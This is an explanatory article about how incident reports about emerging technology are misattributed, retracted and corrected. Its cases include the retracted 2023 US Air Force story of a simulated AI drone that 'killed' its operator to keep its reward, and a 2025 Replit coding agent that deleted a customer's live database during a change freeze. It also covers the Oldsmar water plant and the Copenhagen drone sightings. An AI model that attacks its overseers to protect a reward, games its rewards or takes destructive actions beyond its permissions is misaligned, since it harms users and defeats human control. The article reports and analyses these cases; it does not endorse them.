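# Misattributed and retracted incident reports in the governance of emerging technology

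## How incident reports go wrong and how they are corrected

An incident report is a claim by an official, company, journalist or witness that a harmful or nearly harmful event took place. Governments use these reports to decide whether to close an airspace, warn water and power operators, suspend a company's licence or write a new rule. They rely on them most for new technologies, because there is no long accident record against which to weigh one striking case. Some reports later prove false, some are never proven, and in other cases investigators trace the harm to a different cause. Authorities may already have acted before this becomes clear.

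Most incident reports state that something happened and who or what caused it. The second claim is called the attribution. Either claim can be wrong while the other is correct.

### The 2023 Air Force drone story

In the simplest kind of failure, the person who made a claim fully retracts it. On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a conference on air combat at its London headquarters. Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there about the benefits and hazards of autonomous weapons. On 26 May the society published a long summary, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, edited by Robinson and Bridgewater. It covered Hamilton's talk in a few paragraphs near the end.

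They described "one simulated test" in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human gave the final go or no-go. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it lost out on points when the human gave a no-go. They quoted Hamilton as saying that the drone "killed the operator" because that person was standing in the way of its goal. Hamilton added that after further training penalised killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send the orders to stop.

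The page described a simulated attack on an operator, attributed it to a badly designed reward, and cited a source whose job title fitted the claim. The strongest evidence was Hamilton's phrasing, "We were training it in simulation". It gave no date, programme name or second witness. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* first ran as a report of a real test, but even then it asked when the test had taken place, what sort of simulation was used, and why the designers had only docked points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks outright.

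Hardly anyone noticed the summary for five days. According to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI*, social media accounts began posting screenshots on 31 May, many of which omitted that the supposed attack took place in a simulation. News outlets picked up the story on Thursday 1 June. Channel 4 collected the headlines from Vice, Insider and Fox News, and noted that the Vice article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. By then, Fox News had changed the communication tower to a "control tower".

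On 2 June, the society added a correction to its page in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and described the story as a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, though he still called the result a "plausible outcome". Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reported the same day that an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation.

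Hamilton's statement is a retraction, which is the withdrawal of a claim by the person or body that made it. The correction lag is the time between the first public claim and the first authoritative correction. Here it was nine or ten days counted from the talk, which journalists attended, seven days from the society's page, and about one day from the first big headlines. For most of the lag, nobody was checking the claim because nobody had noticed it. The one-day figure leaves out that period, which makes the system look quick.

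It is less clear how much the correction proved. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated the claim false. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, was more careful. It said that Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, only that no evidence for the event remained once its source had backed away. Before Hamilton's correction came out, The War Zone had raised the related doubt that a Pentagon press office might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Hamilton's retraction largely settles that doubt, since he commanded the operations group at Eglin and was the one person certain to know what he had meant. Still, no outsider searched the test records,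 so it is accurate to say that the claim was retracted by its only source and denied by the institution, which is slightly weaker than saying it was shown false.

The two official explanations also differ a little. Stefanek said others had taken Hamilton's comments out of context, and the Air Force later complained to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, of "inaccurate reporting". Hamilton blamed his own wording. His account fits the published quotation better, since Robinson and Bridgewater had quoted him at length and in the first person plural.

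Neither the fact-checkers nor DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) reported any government measure based on the story. The Pentagon had revised its directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, before Hamilton spoke, so the story could not have caused that revision. Campaigners did use the story. Stop Killer Robots' *US Air Force military simulation of AI operated drone* acknowledged the Air Force's denial and argued in the same sentence that the episode showed an urgent need for international law. That demand cites the incident explicitly, but many rules merely follow an incident, and timing alone cannot show that the incident prompted them. Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) found that posts repeating the original version continued to circulate after the correction.

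### Three errors and the corrections that answer them

An incident report can be wrong because it describes an event that never happened, as with the drone. It can also give the wrong cause for a real event, or understate the cause or severity.

In October 2026, news reports misidentified the cause of an incident at a Swedish television series. On 14 October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) repeated reports that an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, had deleted the final cut of a reality competition. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026), published the same day, already treated that explanation as disputed. On 16 October, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reported the broadcaster TV4's account that human error and a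 failed backup had forced a complete re-edit of *The Challenge Sverige* and pushed its premiere into 2027. TV4 was still denying the AI explanation on 19 October, when *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) covered the story for the trade press.

The loss was real and only its stated cause changed, which makes the correction a reattribution. TV4 was investigating itself, which would normally be a reason for caution, but blaming a botched backup hardly makes it look better than blaming a rogue agent.

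Some investigations end in an unproven closure, which means that investigators could neither confirm nor rule out the original claim. Those who raised the alarm tend to point out that nobody disproved the threat, and sceptics that nobody found it, but an unproven closure supports neither side. How likely the event was still depends on the initial evidence and on how often claims of that kind turn out to be true.

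Correcting a false alarm embarrasses whoever raised it. Understatement gets less attention because the correction often embarrasses the company or agency responsible for the harm, which also tends to hold the evidence. After a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, for instance, the first public account left out the worst of what the car had done.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common these errors are in reports about AI agents. It covers 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and compares each record with the most detailed accessible source, such as a company's own post-mortem, a security advisory or the victim's account.

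| Result of the check | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Confirmed after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Unconfirmed | 7 | 3% |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 | 1% |

Most of the corrections were to a number, a date or the name of a model. The Swedish deletion was one of the two contradicted records. On these figures, records are rarely outright false but often contain small errors, at least among incidents prominent enough for a web search to find. The audit probably overstates the records' accuracy somewhat, because AI agents did most of the checking, a person decided only the cases they could not settle, and a record counts as confirmed when it agrees with a source that may itself be an interested party.

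Agreement between sources does not establish a cause either. Wang and colleagues observe that a report usually describes the outcome and rarely the mechanism, so they went further and treated each attribution as a hypothesis to test. They rebuilt an incident offline twice, once with the hazard that the report blames and once without it, and ran current AI models in both versions. The quantity of interest is

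τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the harm, H is the blamed hazard, and "do" means that the experimenters set the hazard themselves and did not merely observe it. If τ is above zero, the hazard makes the harm more likely.

One of the replicated cases dates from July 2025, when a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr, during a freeze on changes. The report attributed the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site. When the incident was rebuilt with a shared database, current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions, compared with none of 15 when the database was temporary. Across all the replications, agents built on five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present and in at most 1% without it.

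That is good evidence that the blamed causes can produce the reported harms, but it cannot prove that they did, because the researchers had no access to the companies' logs and another cause might have produced the same result. Few attributions in any field are tested even this much before someone acts on them.

### Why first reports err

Witnesses report their interpretations and leave out the observations behind them. For example, a person who sees lights above an airfield reports a drone, and an engineer who finds a foreign address in a log reports an intruder. The conference audience in London heard an anecdote told as if it were a real experience, though they had seen nothing themselves, and two editors wrote it down as a real experience.

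The evidence that would correct the interpretation takes longer to arrive, because somebody has to find the logs, establish that they are complete and work out what they mean. With AI systems, several organizations often hold different parts of the evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that signs of a failure may be spread across a cloud provider, a partner company and the developer of an application built on the model, and that none of them sees everything. Outsiders see even less. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what somebody has reported publicly or chosen to submit, while the developers keep the detailed records.

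The people best placed to know what happened are often silent at first. Investigators have sound reasons to wait, because an early statement can influence what later witnesses remember, damage a prosecution or commit the investigators to a theory they later have to abandon. But public interest peaks during those same days. Defense News asked Hamilton's test wing for an interview with him on 1 June, the day the drone story broke, but was told he was unavailable, and the uncorrected version went largely unchallenged that day.

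Officials come under pressure to name a cause before they know it. A minister or police chief who answers "we do not know yet" for a third day risks looking negligent, and the easiest cause to name is usually one already in the news. When a threat is already in the news, more reports of it appear and each is easier to believe. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its autonomous-weapons policy, told DefenseScoop that a year earlier the drone story might have interested only a few specialists. It surfaced in a week when technology executives were warning in an open letter that AI could wipe out humanity.

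A BBC reporter spent several hours calling experts in defence and AI, all of whom were very sceptical of the story (*US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*). Scharre said that systems that learn from rewards do exploit loopholes, such as a Tetris program that paused the game just before losing, but that they rarely do so through some higher understanding of who controls them. A few calls to experts before publication would probably have slowed the story down.

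Some first reports are dishonest. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that searches social media for signs of AI systems deceiving their users, lists doctored screenshots and exaggerated descriptions among the ways a post can mislead. To reduce this risk, it uses the lower of two scores when in doubt, but it acknowledges that some inauthentic reports may still get through.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

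An authority that acts on a false report spends money, disrupts people who did nothing wrong and loses some of the trust it will need for its next warning. A wrong attribution can do longer-lasting damage, because the resulting rule addresses the wrong problem. Data from Wang and colleagues show how this could happen with AI agents. Of the 72 incidents in their set that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker; the agent was carrying out its task and missed an ordinary hazard. A regulator who mistook such incidents for hacking might require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Those defences would not have helped in these 62 cases, because there were no hidden instructions to detect.

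A correct diagnosis can make a problem easy to fix. When the researchers added a warning that named the actual hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for one of them. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%.

Waiting for a diagnosis of that quality also has drawbacks. The study by Wang and colleagues appeared more than a year after the Replit deletion, and in the meantime other companies went on giving agents access to live systems. If a reported threat is real and spreading, more people are harmed with each week of investigation, so a rule that requires proof before any action will fail most badly where the harm grows fastest. A retraction also doesn't show that the danger behind a story is imaginary. Hamilton withdrew his claim that the event had happened but stood by the warning, and Scharre, who had doubted the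 story from the start, thought it was a good thought experiment because such systems do sometimes behave in surprising ways.

Authorities therefore have to choose an alert threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before they issue a warning or take an emergency measure. A sensible choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be and how easily they could undo the measure. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same trade-off inside AI companies, where people must check a growing volume of automated alerts by hand. A higher threshold would reduce this work, but the monitors already miss many incidents. In one study of cloud-based AI services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

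## The reported water-system hacks in Illinois (2011) and Florida (2021)

Twice in ten years, American officials reported that a hacker had tampered with a public water system, and federal investigators then found no hacker. The Illinois report was discredited within days of reaching the press. The Florida report was accepted for more than two years, and in that time federal officials cited it in a national advisory, in testimony to Congress and at the launch of a new rule.

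### The burnt-out pump in Illinois

In June 2011 Jim Mimlitz, a contractor from the St. Louis area, was on a family holiday in Russia when the Curran-Gardner Public Water District, near Springfield, Illinois, called his mobile phone. His company had helped set up the district's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software that staff use to watch and operate pumps and valves. The district asked him to look at some historical data, so he logged in under his own username, read the charts and gave his advice without mentioning that he was in Russia.

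Five months later a pump failed. Zetter (2011) traced what happened next in *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*. On 8 November the district called in a computer repairman, who searched the SCADA logs and found a Russian internet address beside Mimlitz's username. The district told environmental regulators, out of what one of its trustees called "an abundance of caution", and the information then reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, one of the "fusion centres" that American states set up after the attacks of September 2001 to share information among state police, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

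On 10 November the centre circulated a report entitled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It described hackers stealing passwords from the software vendor, entering the system from Russia and switching it on and off until the pump burned out, though nobody had observed any of this. The logs contained a login from Russia five months before the failure, but Mimlitz said they showed no sign of anyone switching the system on or off. The report also linked the supposed intrusion to glitches that operators had noticed in their remote access over the previous two or three months, which Mimlitz blamed on an old computer and another contractor's botched network change. Nobody at the centre called him, although his username appeared next to the suspicious internet address. A 2016 alert about a Vermont electricity utility relied on a similarly thin link to an internet address.

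The centre meant the report for emergency managers and other officials on a mailing list, but it reached Joe Weiss, a consultant on the security of industrial control systems who had predicted such an attack for years. Weiss wrote about it on his blog on 17 November and passed details to journalists (CNN, 2011). On 18 November a DHS spokesman said there was "no credible corroborated data" pointing to a risk to infrastructure or the public (Krebs on Security, 2011). Dozens of news stories nevertheless presented the pump as the first piece of American infrastructure destroyed by a hacker. Earlier that year Pentagon officials had said that the United States would treat an attack on critical infrastructure as an act of war if it caused widespread casualties, so a careless attribution to Russia could have had consequences well beyond Springfield.

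ICS-CERT, the DHS team that responds to incidents in industrial control systems, issued the correction. It had learned of the report only on 16 November. Its analysts examined a log file, which did not support the claim, then joined the FBI at the plant to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more logs. DHS announced the result on 22 November, and ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) set it out a day later. The investigators found no evidence of an intrusion or of stolen passwords, and concluded that there was "no malicious or unauthorized traffic from Russia". This wording did not rule out authorised traffic from Russia, which had occurred, but ICS-CERT did not mention Mimlitz or his holiday. It said that it was still analysing why the pump had failed.

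The public learned the rest on 30 November, when Zetter published an interview with Mimlitz in *Wired*. A day later, he told the Associated Press (2011) that he had spent nearly four hours with the federal investigators the week before, and that a phone call at the outset "would have defused the whole thing immediately". He said the logs pointed to an electrical or mechanical fault. The Illinois case is a reattribution because the pump did burn out. It is a fairly strong one because the investigators, besides finding no hacker, could explain the one piece of evidence that had suggested one.

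*DHS Issued False 'Water Pump Hack' Report; Called It a 'Success'* (Zetter, 2012) describes a later inquiry into the fusion centres by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which found that DHS had made the same mistake. On 15 November 2011, five days after the state centre's report, the DHS intelligence office issued its own report presenting the hack as fact, although DHS guidelines forbade reporting a theory or hunch. The office then put the claim into a daily intelligence briefing for Congress and the intelligence agencies. It sent its readers no correction when ICS-CERT and the FBI showed that the story was wrong. Its officials told the Senate investigators that such reports were not finished intelligence, and that this one had been a success because it did what it was supposed to do, "generate interest".

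DHS publicly blamed the state centre and pointed out that a DHS report would have needed approval from six offices. The Illinois State Police, which runs the centre, replied that federal representatives had helped to compile the centre's report. A police spokeswoman said the centre's internal review was looking at how Weiss had obtained the document, and that DHS and the other agencies were responsible for finding out how the false claims had got into it.

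### Friday 5 February 2021 in Oldsmar

Oldsmar is a city of about 15,000 people near Tampa, Florida. Its treatment plant adds small amounts of sodium hydroxide, or lye, to make the water less acidic. Lye burns tissue in high concentrations and is the main ingredient of liquid drain cleaner.

At about 8 a.m. on 5 February, a plant operator noticed that someone had connected remotely to the computer that controls the chemicals, but did nothing because supervisors often connected that way. At about 1:30 p.m. the cursor began to move again. For three to five minutes it moved around the screen, opened the control software and raised the sodium hydroxide setting from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator immediately put the setting back and called a supervisor. According to an incident report that ProPublica obtained, the city contacted the county sheriff's office at 4:17 p.m., nearly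 three hours later.

Sheriff Bob Gualtieri held a press conference on Monday 8 February with the mayor and the city manager, Al Braithwaite. "Someone hacked into the system, not just once but twice," he said, according to KPBS's *FBI Called In After Hacker Tries To Poison Tampa-Area City's Water*. He had no suspect and did not know whether the intruder was in the United States or abroad. The officials stressed that nobody had been in danger. The altered water would have needed 24 to 36 hours to reach any taps, and Braithwaite said sensors throughout the system would have raised an alarm as soon as the water's alkalinity changed. The incident did not test the alarms, because the operator had reset the level before they were needed. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral who directed a congressional commission on cybersecurity, doubted they would have helped, since an intruder who could reach the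 lye controls might have been able to reach the alarms too.

The account rested chiefly on what one operator had seen, which was a cursor moving and a number changing on a screen. The involvement of a hacker was an inference, though a reasonable one on the day. Eight days after the press conference, the mayor was still certain, telling the city council, "We were breached, there's no question."

### What the FBI said in 2023

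On 20 March 2023 Braithwaite, by then the former city manager, told a conference of public administrators that the affair had been a "non-event". Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* quoted him as saying, "The FBI concluded there was nothing, no evidence of any access from the outside". He said the operator credited with catching the hacker had probably been "banging on his keyboard". In remarks that ABC Action News published, he said that after four months of investigation and a federal grand jury subpoena, "the FBI conclusion was it didn't happen."

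The FBI's Tampa office at first declined to comment, but in April it gave several news organizations a one-sentence statement. According to FOX 13's *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*, the bureau said that its investigation could not confirm that a "targeted cyber intrusion" had set off the incident.

The FBI's statement is weaker than Braithwaite's claim, because failing to confirm an intrusion is different from concluding that none took place. The word "targeted" also leaves open that a stranger got into a badly protected system without having chosen Oldsmar, and the statement does not mention an employee. Braithwaite may have accurately repeated what agents told him in private, but the FBI has not said it publicly. Several newsrooms did not clearly distinguish the two accounts. ABC Action News reported that Braithwaite and the FBI both now thought an employee was the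 likely cause. WUSF's *Official says 'hack' of Oldsmar city water treatment plant* said that the FBI had found no evidence of an attack, then quoted the FBI's weaker statement.

WaterISAC, through which American water utilities share security information, suggested an innocent explanation in an early analysis. An authorised person might have meant to raise the setting from 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* mentioned this suggestion in 2023. Typing 111 in front of two leftover zeros gives 11,100, which would explain why an attacker seemed to have picked such an odd number. WaterISAC had in mind an authorised connection, perhaps a colleague working remotely, whereas Braithwaite blamed the operator at the keyboard. His account therefore has to explain why that operator reported a cursor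 moving by itself.

The FBI's inquiry into Oldsmar therefore ended with the hack unproven, and in April 2023 the sheriff's office still described its own case as open. Federal investigators found no trace of an intruder in four months, which is evidence against a hack. That evidence is weaker than it would be at a better-run plant, because staff at Oldsmar shared a single password and the connection records may not have been good enough to distinguish an outsider from a supervisor.

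### The policies that cited Oldsmar

On 11 February 2021, three days after the press conference, the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and an information-sharing centre for state and local governments issued a joint advisory, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* (2021). The agencies stated as fact that "unidentified cyber actors" had gained unauthorised access to the plant and raised the lye setting. They hedged only about the method, which was "likely" poor passwords and an outdated operating system and "possibly" TeamViewer, a remote-control program for computers. Three pages of general security advice followed. CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems*, a second federal advisory for the water sector, came out in October 2021, and a copy on Vulners, a database of software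 vulnerabilities, links to the Oldsmar advisory.

Oldsmar became a standard example in Congress. Eric Goldstein, CISA's head of cyber security, testified on 10 March 2021 that it illustrated "the gravest risk that CISA sees from a national standpoint". In April 2022 CISA's director, Jen Easterly, cited it at a budget hearing to support a $1 billion grant programme for states and localities. In March 2023 the Biden administration announced new cyber security requirements for water systems, and CyberScoop reported that Radhika Fox, an EPA official, mentioned Oldsmar on the call presenting them. The incident was therefore part of the public case for the requirements, but the EPA may have acted the same way without it, especially since a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021 and pushed policy in the same direction.

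The link is easier to see within Florida. Braithwaite said that other cities in the state, afraid of copycats, quickly got their requests for security money approved after the incident, and he counted this as a benefit of the sheriff's press conferences.

Some measures that look like responses to the Oldsmar incident were adopted before it. A law that Congress passed in 2018 gave Oldsmar until 30 June 2021 to assess its own security risks. New York, New Jersey and Connecticut had also adopted stricter rules for water utilities before the incident.

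If Braithwaite was right that the investigation took four months, the FBI had finished by about June 2021. Easterly cited the attack ten months after that date and Fox 21 months after it. Braithwaite also mentioned an "interesting exchange" with the EPA's general counsel during the investigation, so someone at the EPA may have known that the attack was in doubt. The agency told CyberScoop only that it was "not directly involved" in the incident.

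### Documents that kept the attack

By May 2024, CISA had amended the joint advisory, *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, to include the FBI's sentence about being unable to confirm a targeted intrusion and a note that nobody could confirm TeamViewer's role. The agency had also reworded a passage that described TeamViewer as a tool for attackers so that it covered remote access tools in general. But the opening sentence still stated that unidentified cyber actors had broken in, and the FBI's doubt appeared only at the end of the same paragraph. The list of revisions stopped at 12 February 2021, so a reader checking it would conclude that the advisory had not changed since the week of the incident. A short companion notice from CISA repeats the original claim without correction.

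Other websites did not update their copies even to this extent. In May 2024 the Maryland Rural Water Association still had the original wording on its website. WaterISAC, whose analysts had raised the possibility of human error early on, was still hosting the 2021 advisory in May 2026. In August 2026 a Massachusetts state page, *Notice to Public Water Suppliers*, still linked to a news story about a hacker and described the case as "currently an active investigation".

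Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study for the Department of Energy, may be the most influential of these documents. It uses Oldsmar as a worked example of how staff could spot an attack early, and attributes six attack techniques to "an adversary" that would have left 23 noticeable signs. The laboratory derived these from press coverage and a standard catalogue of techniques, without any logs from the plant. If there was no adversary, most of the signs never existed. The laboratory appears to have reposted the study in December 2025, stating that it had not updated it since publication. CyberScoop relied on the study to describe the afternoon's events in the same article that reported the FBI's doubts, and so presented part of the 2021 press account as a national laboratory's finding.

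Oldsmar thus remained on record as an attack in 2025 and 2026, mostly because nobody had updated old pages. Leaving an old page uncorrected is a lesser fault than repeating the claim in a new official statement, but a plant manager looking for guidance would struggle to tell the two apart.

### Was the advice sound anyway?

Jennifer Lyn Walker, WaterISAC's director of infrastructure cyber defence, told CyberScoop in 2023 that some details of the incident might have changed, but the weaknesses investigators found at Oldsmar were still typical of small utilities. Dave Aitel, a security specialist, had made a similar point about Illinois. When the fusion centre said it was investigating the leak, Aitel (2011) remarked sarcastically that there was evidently no need to ask why people could log into the district's controls "from all over the world".

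The Oldsmar plant had real security weaknesses, whether or not a hacker got in. ProPublica reported that every computer there used the same password, that no firewall separated the controls from the internet, and that the city had replaced TeamViewer six months earlier but never disconnected it. Evidence from elsewhere also supported the advice. Since January 2019, for example, New York's state auditors had recorded 239 findings about weak passwords at municipal facilities, including water systems.

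The defence is weaker once the advice is matched to the possible causes. Strong passwords, a second login step and a newer version of Windows would not have stopped an employee from typing the wrong number. The advisory's best recommendation for that case was to install a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, which protects the public equally from hackers and operator error. The advisory did not include the obvious software remedy for a typing error, a limit on the values that the control screen will accept. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the Oldsmar controls allowed a wide range of settings because the local groundwater varies. If the agencies had known in February 2021 that operator error was a serious possibility, they would probably have put such limits near the top of their list.

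The defence also fails for statements about the threat. A vulnerability shows that an attacker could get in, but it is little evidence of how many attackers there are. Easterly argued for grants by saying that water utilities were "target rich — as we saw with Oldsmar", which treats the incident as evidence that attackers were already targeting small plants.

Better evidence of that came in July 2026, when a coordinated cyberattack struck more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definitive conclusion. The FBI and the EPA then issued an alert that attackers were tampering with programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, and had caused flooding and losses of water pressure (The Philadelphia Inquirer,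 2026). These attacks bear out the general worry of 2021, but they only partly support the advisory's specific advice, because the advisory concentrated on desktop-sharing programs and old versions of Windows, while the 2026 alert concerned controllers connected to the internet.

### Why one correction took days and the other two years

The length of the lag depends on which claim one follows.

| Claim | First made | Corrected | Lag |
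|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois fusion centre's report (confidential) | 10 November 2011 | 22 November 2011 | 12 days |
| Weiss's public account of that report | 17 November 2011 | 22 November 2011 | 5 days |
| DHS intelligence report (confidential) | 15 November 2011 | Not by October 2012 | Over 10 months |
| Sheriff's press conference on Oldsmar | 8 February 2021 | April 2023 | About 26 months |
| Joint advisory on Oldsmar | 11 February 2021 | In part, by May 2024 | Up to 39 months |

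The Illinois correction came five days after the first public claim. The usual figure of about two weeks is counted from the confidential report.

Better records explain some of the difference. The logs at Curran-Gardner tied the suspicious login to one man's username, and investigators were able to explain it once they spoke to him. At Oldsmar, employees shared a password, so investigators had no particular person to ask. Even so, the FBI's investigation there seems to have taken only four months, so most of the delay, about 22 months, came after it finished.

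During that time, those who knew the answer had little reason to publish it. The FBI cited legal restrictions on discussing its investigations. The sheriff's office, which had announced the hack, kept its case open and declined to comment, and the city referred questions back to law enforcement. The operator, a hero in 2021, stood to be blamed. In Illinois, by contrast, Mimlitz was free to talk to reporters and had reason to, because the press had portrayed him as a Russian hacker, or at least as the hacker's dupe. The leak also helped. ICS-CERT wrote that it took the "highly unusual" step of naming an affected utility because unconfirmed information was already public.

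Agencies also seem to correct other bodies' mistakes more readily than their own. As far as the public knew, the claim that DHS rejected in November 2011 came from the State of Illinois. The FBI, CISA and the EPA had all endorsed the Oldsmar advisory, so a prompt correction would have meant contradicting themselves. Two cases are limited evidence, but the uncorrected DHS intelligence report fits the same pattern, and it came to light only because of a Senate investigation.

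## Airspace closed over unconfirmed drones in Copenhagen (2025) and El Paso (2026)

A light seen over a runway at night may leave no evidence except witnesses' memories, whereas a remote login at a waterworks is recorded in a log. The authorities also have only minutes to decide whether to close the airspace, because a heavy drone could bring down an airliner.

London's Gatwick Airport set the precedent. Staff reported a drone on the evening of 19 December 2018, and the airport kept its runway shut for most of the next 33 hours. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting some 140,000 passengers. Sussex Police collected 129 sighting reports and considered 109 of them credible, but nobody found wreckage, a clear picture or an operator. The force arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid £200,000 in damages and legal costs. It closed its inquiry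 in September 2019, maintaining that witnesses had seen at least two drones, although one of its senior detectives had said days after the closure that there might never have been a drone. Ministers cited Gatwick when they widened the no-fly zone around airports from one kilometre to five in March 2019. The registration scheme for drone owners that began later that year was already required by rules made in May 2018, seven months before the closure.

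### From a sighting to an "attack"

On the evening of 22 September 2025, an employee at Copenhagen Airport raised the alarm after noticing two objects in the sky. "There are two drones. They are large. It's not toys," she reported, according to sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026), an English summary of an investigation by Andreas Munk of the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet. Within minutes the authorities closed the airspace to everything except emergency landings. Flights stopped for about four hours, and Rothe (2025), in *Drones over Copenhagen airport disrupt air traffic*, put the number of passengers affected at about 20,000.

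Over the next day officials described the event in increasingly definite terms. AP's *Unidentified drones flew over Copenhagen's airport, prompting worries Russia could be involved* (2025) quoted a police account of two to three drones that had disappeared after several hours, with no sign that their operators meant to hurt anyone. TimesLIVE's *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say* (2025) reported that police added on Tuesday that the drones appeared to have had "a capable operator" who wanted to demonstrate certain abilities. The police had no suspect. The same day Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident "the most serious attack" on Denmark's critical infrastructure, a phrase that Burke and Silk (2025) put at the top of their story, *Denmark PM*. She did not directly blame Russia or rule it out, and Russia denied involvement.

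Within a day, an airport worker's sighting had been described as a drone flight, a skilled pilot's demonstration and an attack on the country. "Capable operator" was a vague attribution, and it presupposed that there had been a drone.

Recent events made an attack easy to believe. Justice Minister Nicolai Wammen later recalled that European airports were suffering cyberattacks, Poland had restricted some of its airspace, and Copenhagen was about to host an EU summit. On the evening of 24 September, people also reported drones near the airports at Esbjerg, Sønderborg and Skrydstrup, and soon afterwards near Billund. Several airports and the air force's main fighter base temporarily suspended operations.

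### What governments did

Denmark banned civilian drone flights nationwide during the week of the summit. Germany's air-defence frigate *Hamburg* came to the Baltic and France sent 35 people with anti-drone equipment, according to DroneXL's *Denmark quietly debunks drone sightings* (2025). This trade-press article was already sceptical of the sightings.

The Danish military put extra soldiers on watch and brought in frigates, infantry fighting vehicles and fighter aircraft. Its headquarters, the Defence Command (Forsvarskommandoen), later reviewed the response in *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), the unclassified summary of a longer evaluation. The haste showed in the letters inviting allied troops, which told their governments that NATO's agreement on the legal status of visiting forces would apply, although in principle it doesn't cover an operation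 under Danish national command.

These emergency steps were clearly a reaction to the sightings, but the longer-term spending is harder to trace to them. In a written answer to a parliamentary committee, Folketinget's *FOU Alm.del* (2025), the government cited the Copenhagen incident and later ones and said Denmark needed more capacity to deal with drones. It said there was "no doubt" that drones had been active over the country in recent weeks, including over military areas, but conceded that it was notoriously difficult to prove a drone came from a foreign state.

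On 11 October 2025 the Danish government announced funding for counter-drone equipment and for AI software to help commanders make decisions. According to Forsvarskommandoen, the military had already planned to buy counter-drone systems, drawing on experience in Ukraine, to protect a brigade and important bases in a war, with a first capability due in 2027. It says the September sightings persuaded the military that it also needed more mobile equipment that could be used among civilians in peacetime, and it redirected the existing money to buy this equipment.

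The European Union's plan for a "drone wall", a network of sensors and weapons along its eastern side, also predates the Copenhagen closure. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for one on 10 September, hours after Russian drones had entered Poland and twelve days before the airport closed. EU leaders discussed it at their summit in Copenhagen on 1 October. The closure gave them a local example, but an undisputed incursion had prompted the proposal.

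Some national programmes are more closely tied to the wave of sightings. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* lists Belgium's new detection systems among the responses, along with Dutch plans to spend up to €2.5 billion on mobile weapons platforms, an anti-drone cannon and equipment for detection and jamming. The war in Ukraine would have been reason enough for much of this spending even without the sightings.

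### Nine months of police work

Copenhagen Police announced their findings on 25 June 2026, nine months after the sighting. "We cannot confirm that there has been drone activity in and around the airport," Chief Police Inspector Søren Thomassen told reporters, adding that the police could not rule it out. Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026), in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, reported that the force had identified no suspects and had closed the case. The reason for the airport's closure therefore remains unproven.

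The police had questioned witnesses and reviewed video and technical data on air and sea traffic, according to B.T.'s *Københavns Politi præsenterer konklusioner af droneefterforskning* (2026). Their stated purpose was to find out whether anyone could be held criminally liable. That is a narrower question than what was in the sky, and police without a suspect have little reason to keep investigating the broader one. No Danish body was responsible for establishing what happened regardless of criminal liability, as an air accident investigator does after a crash.

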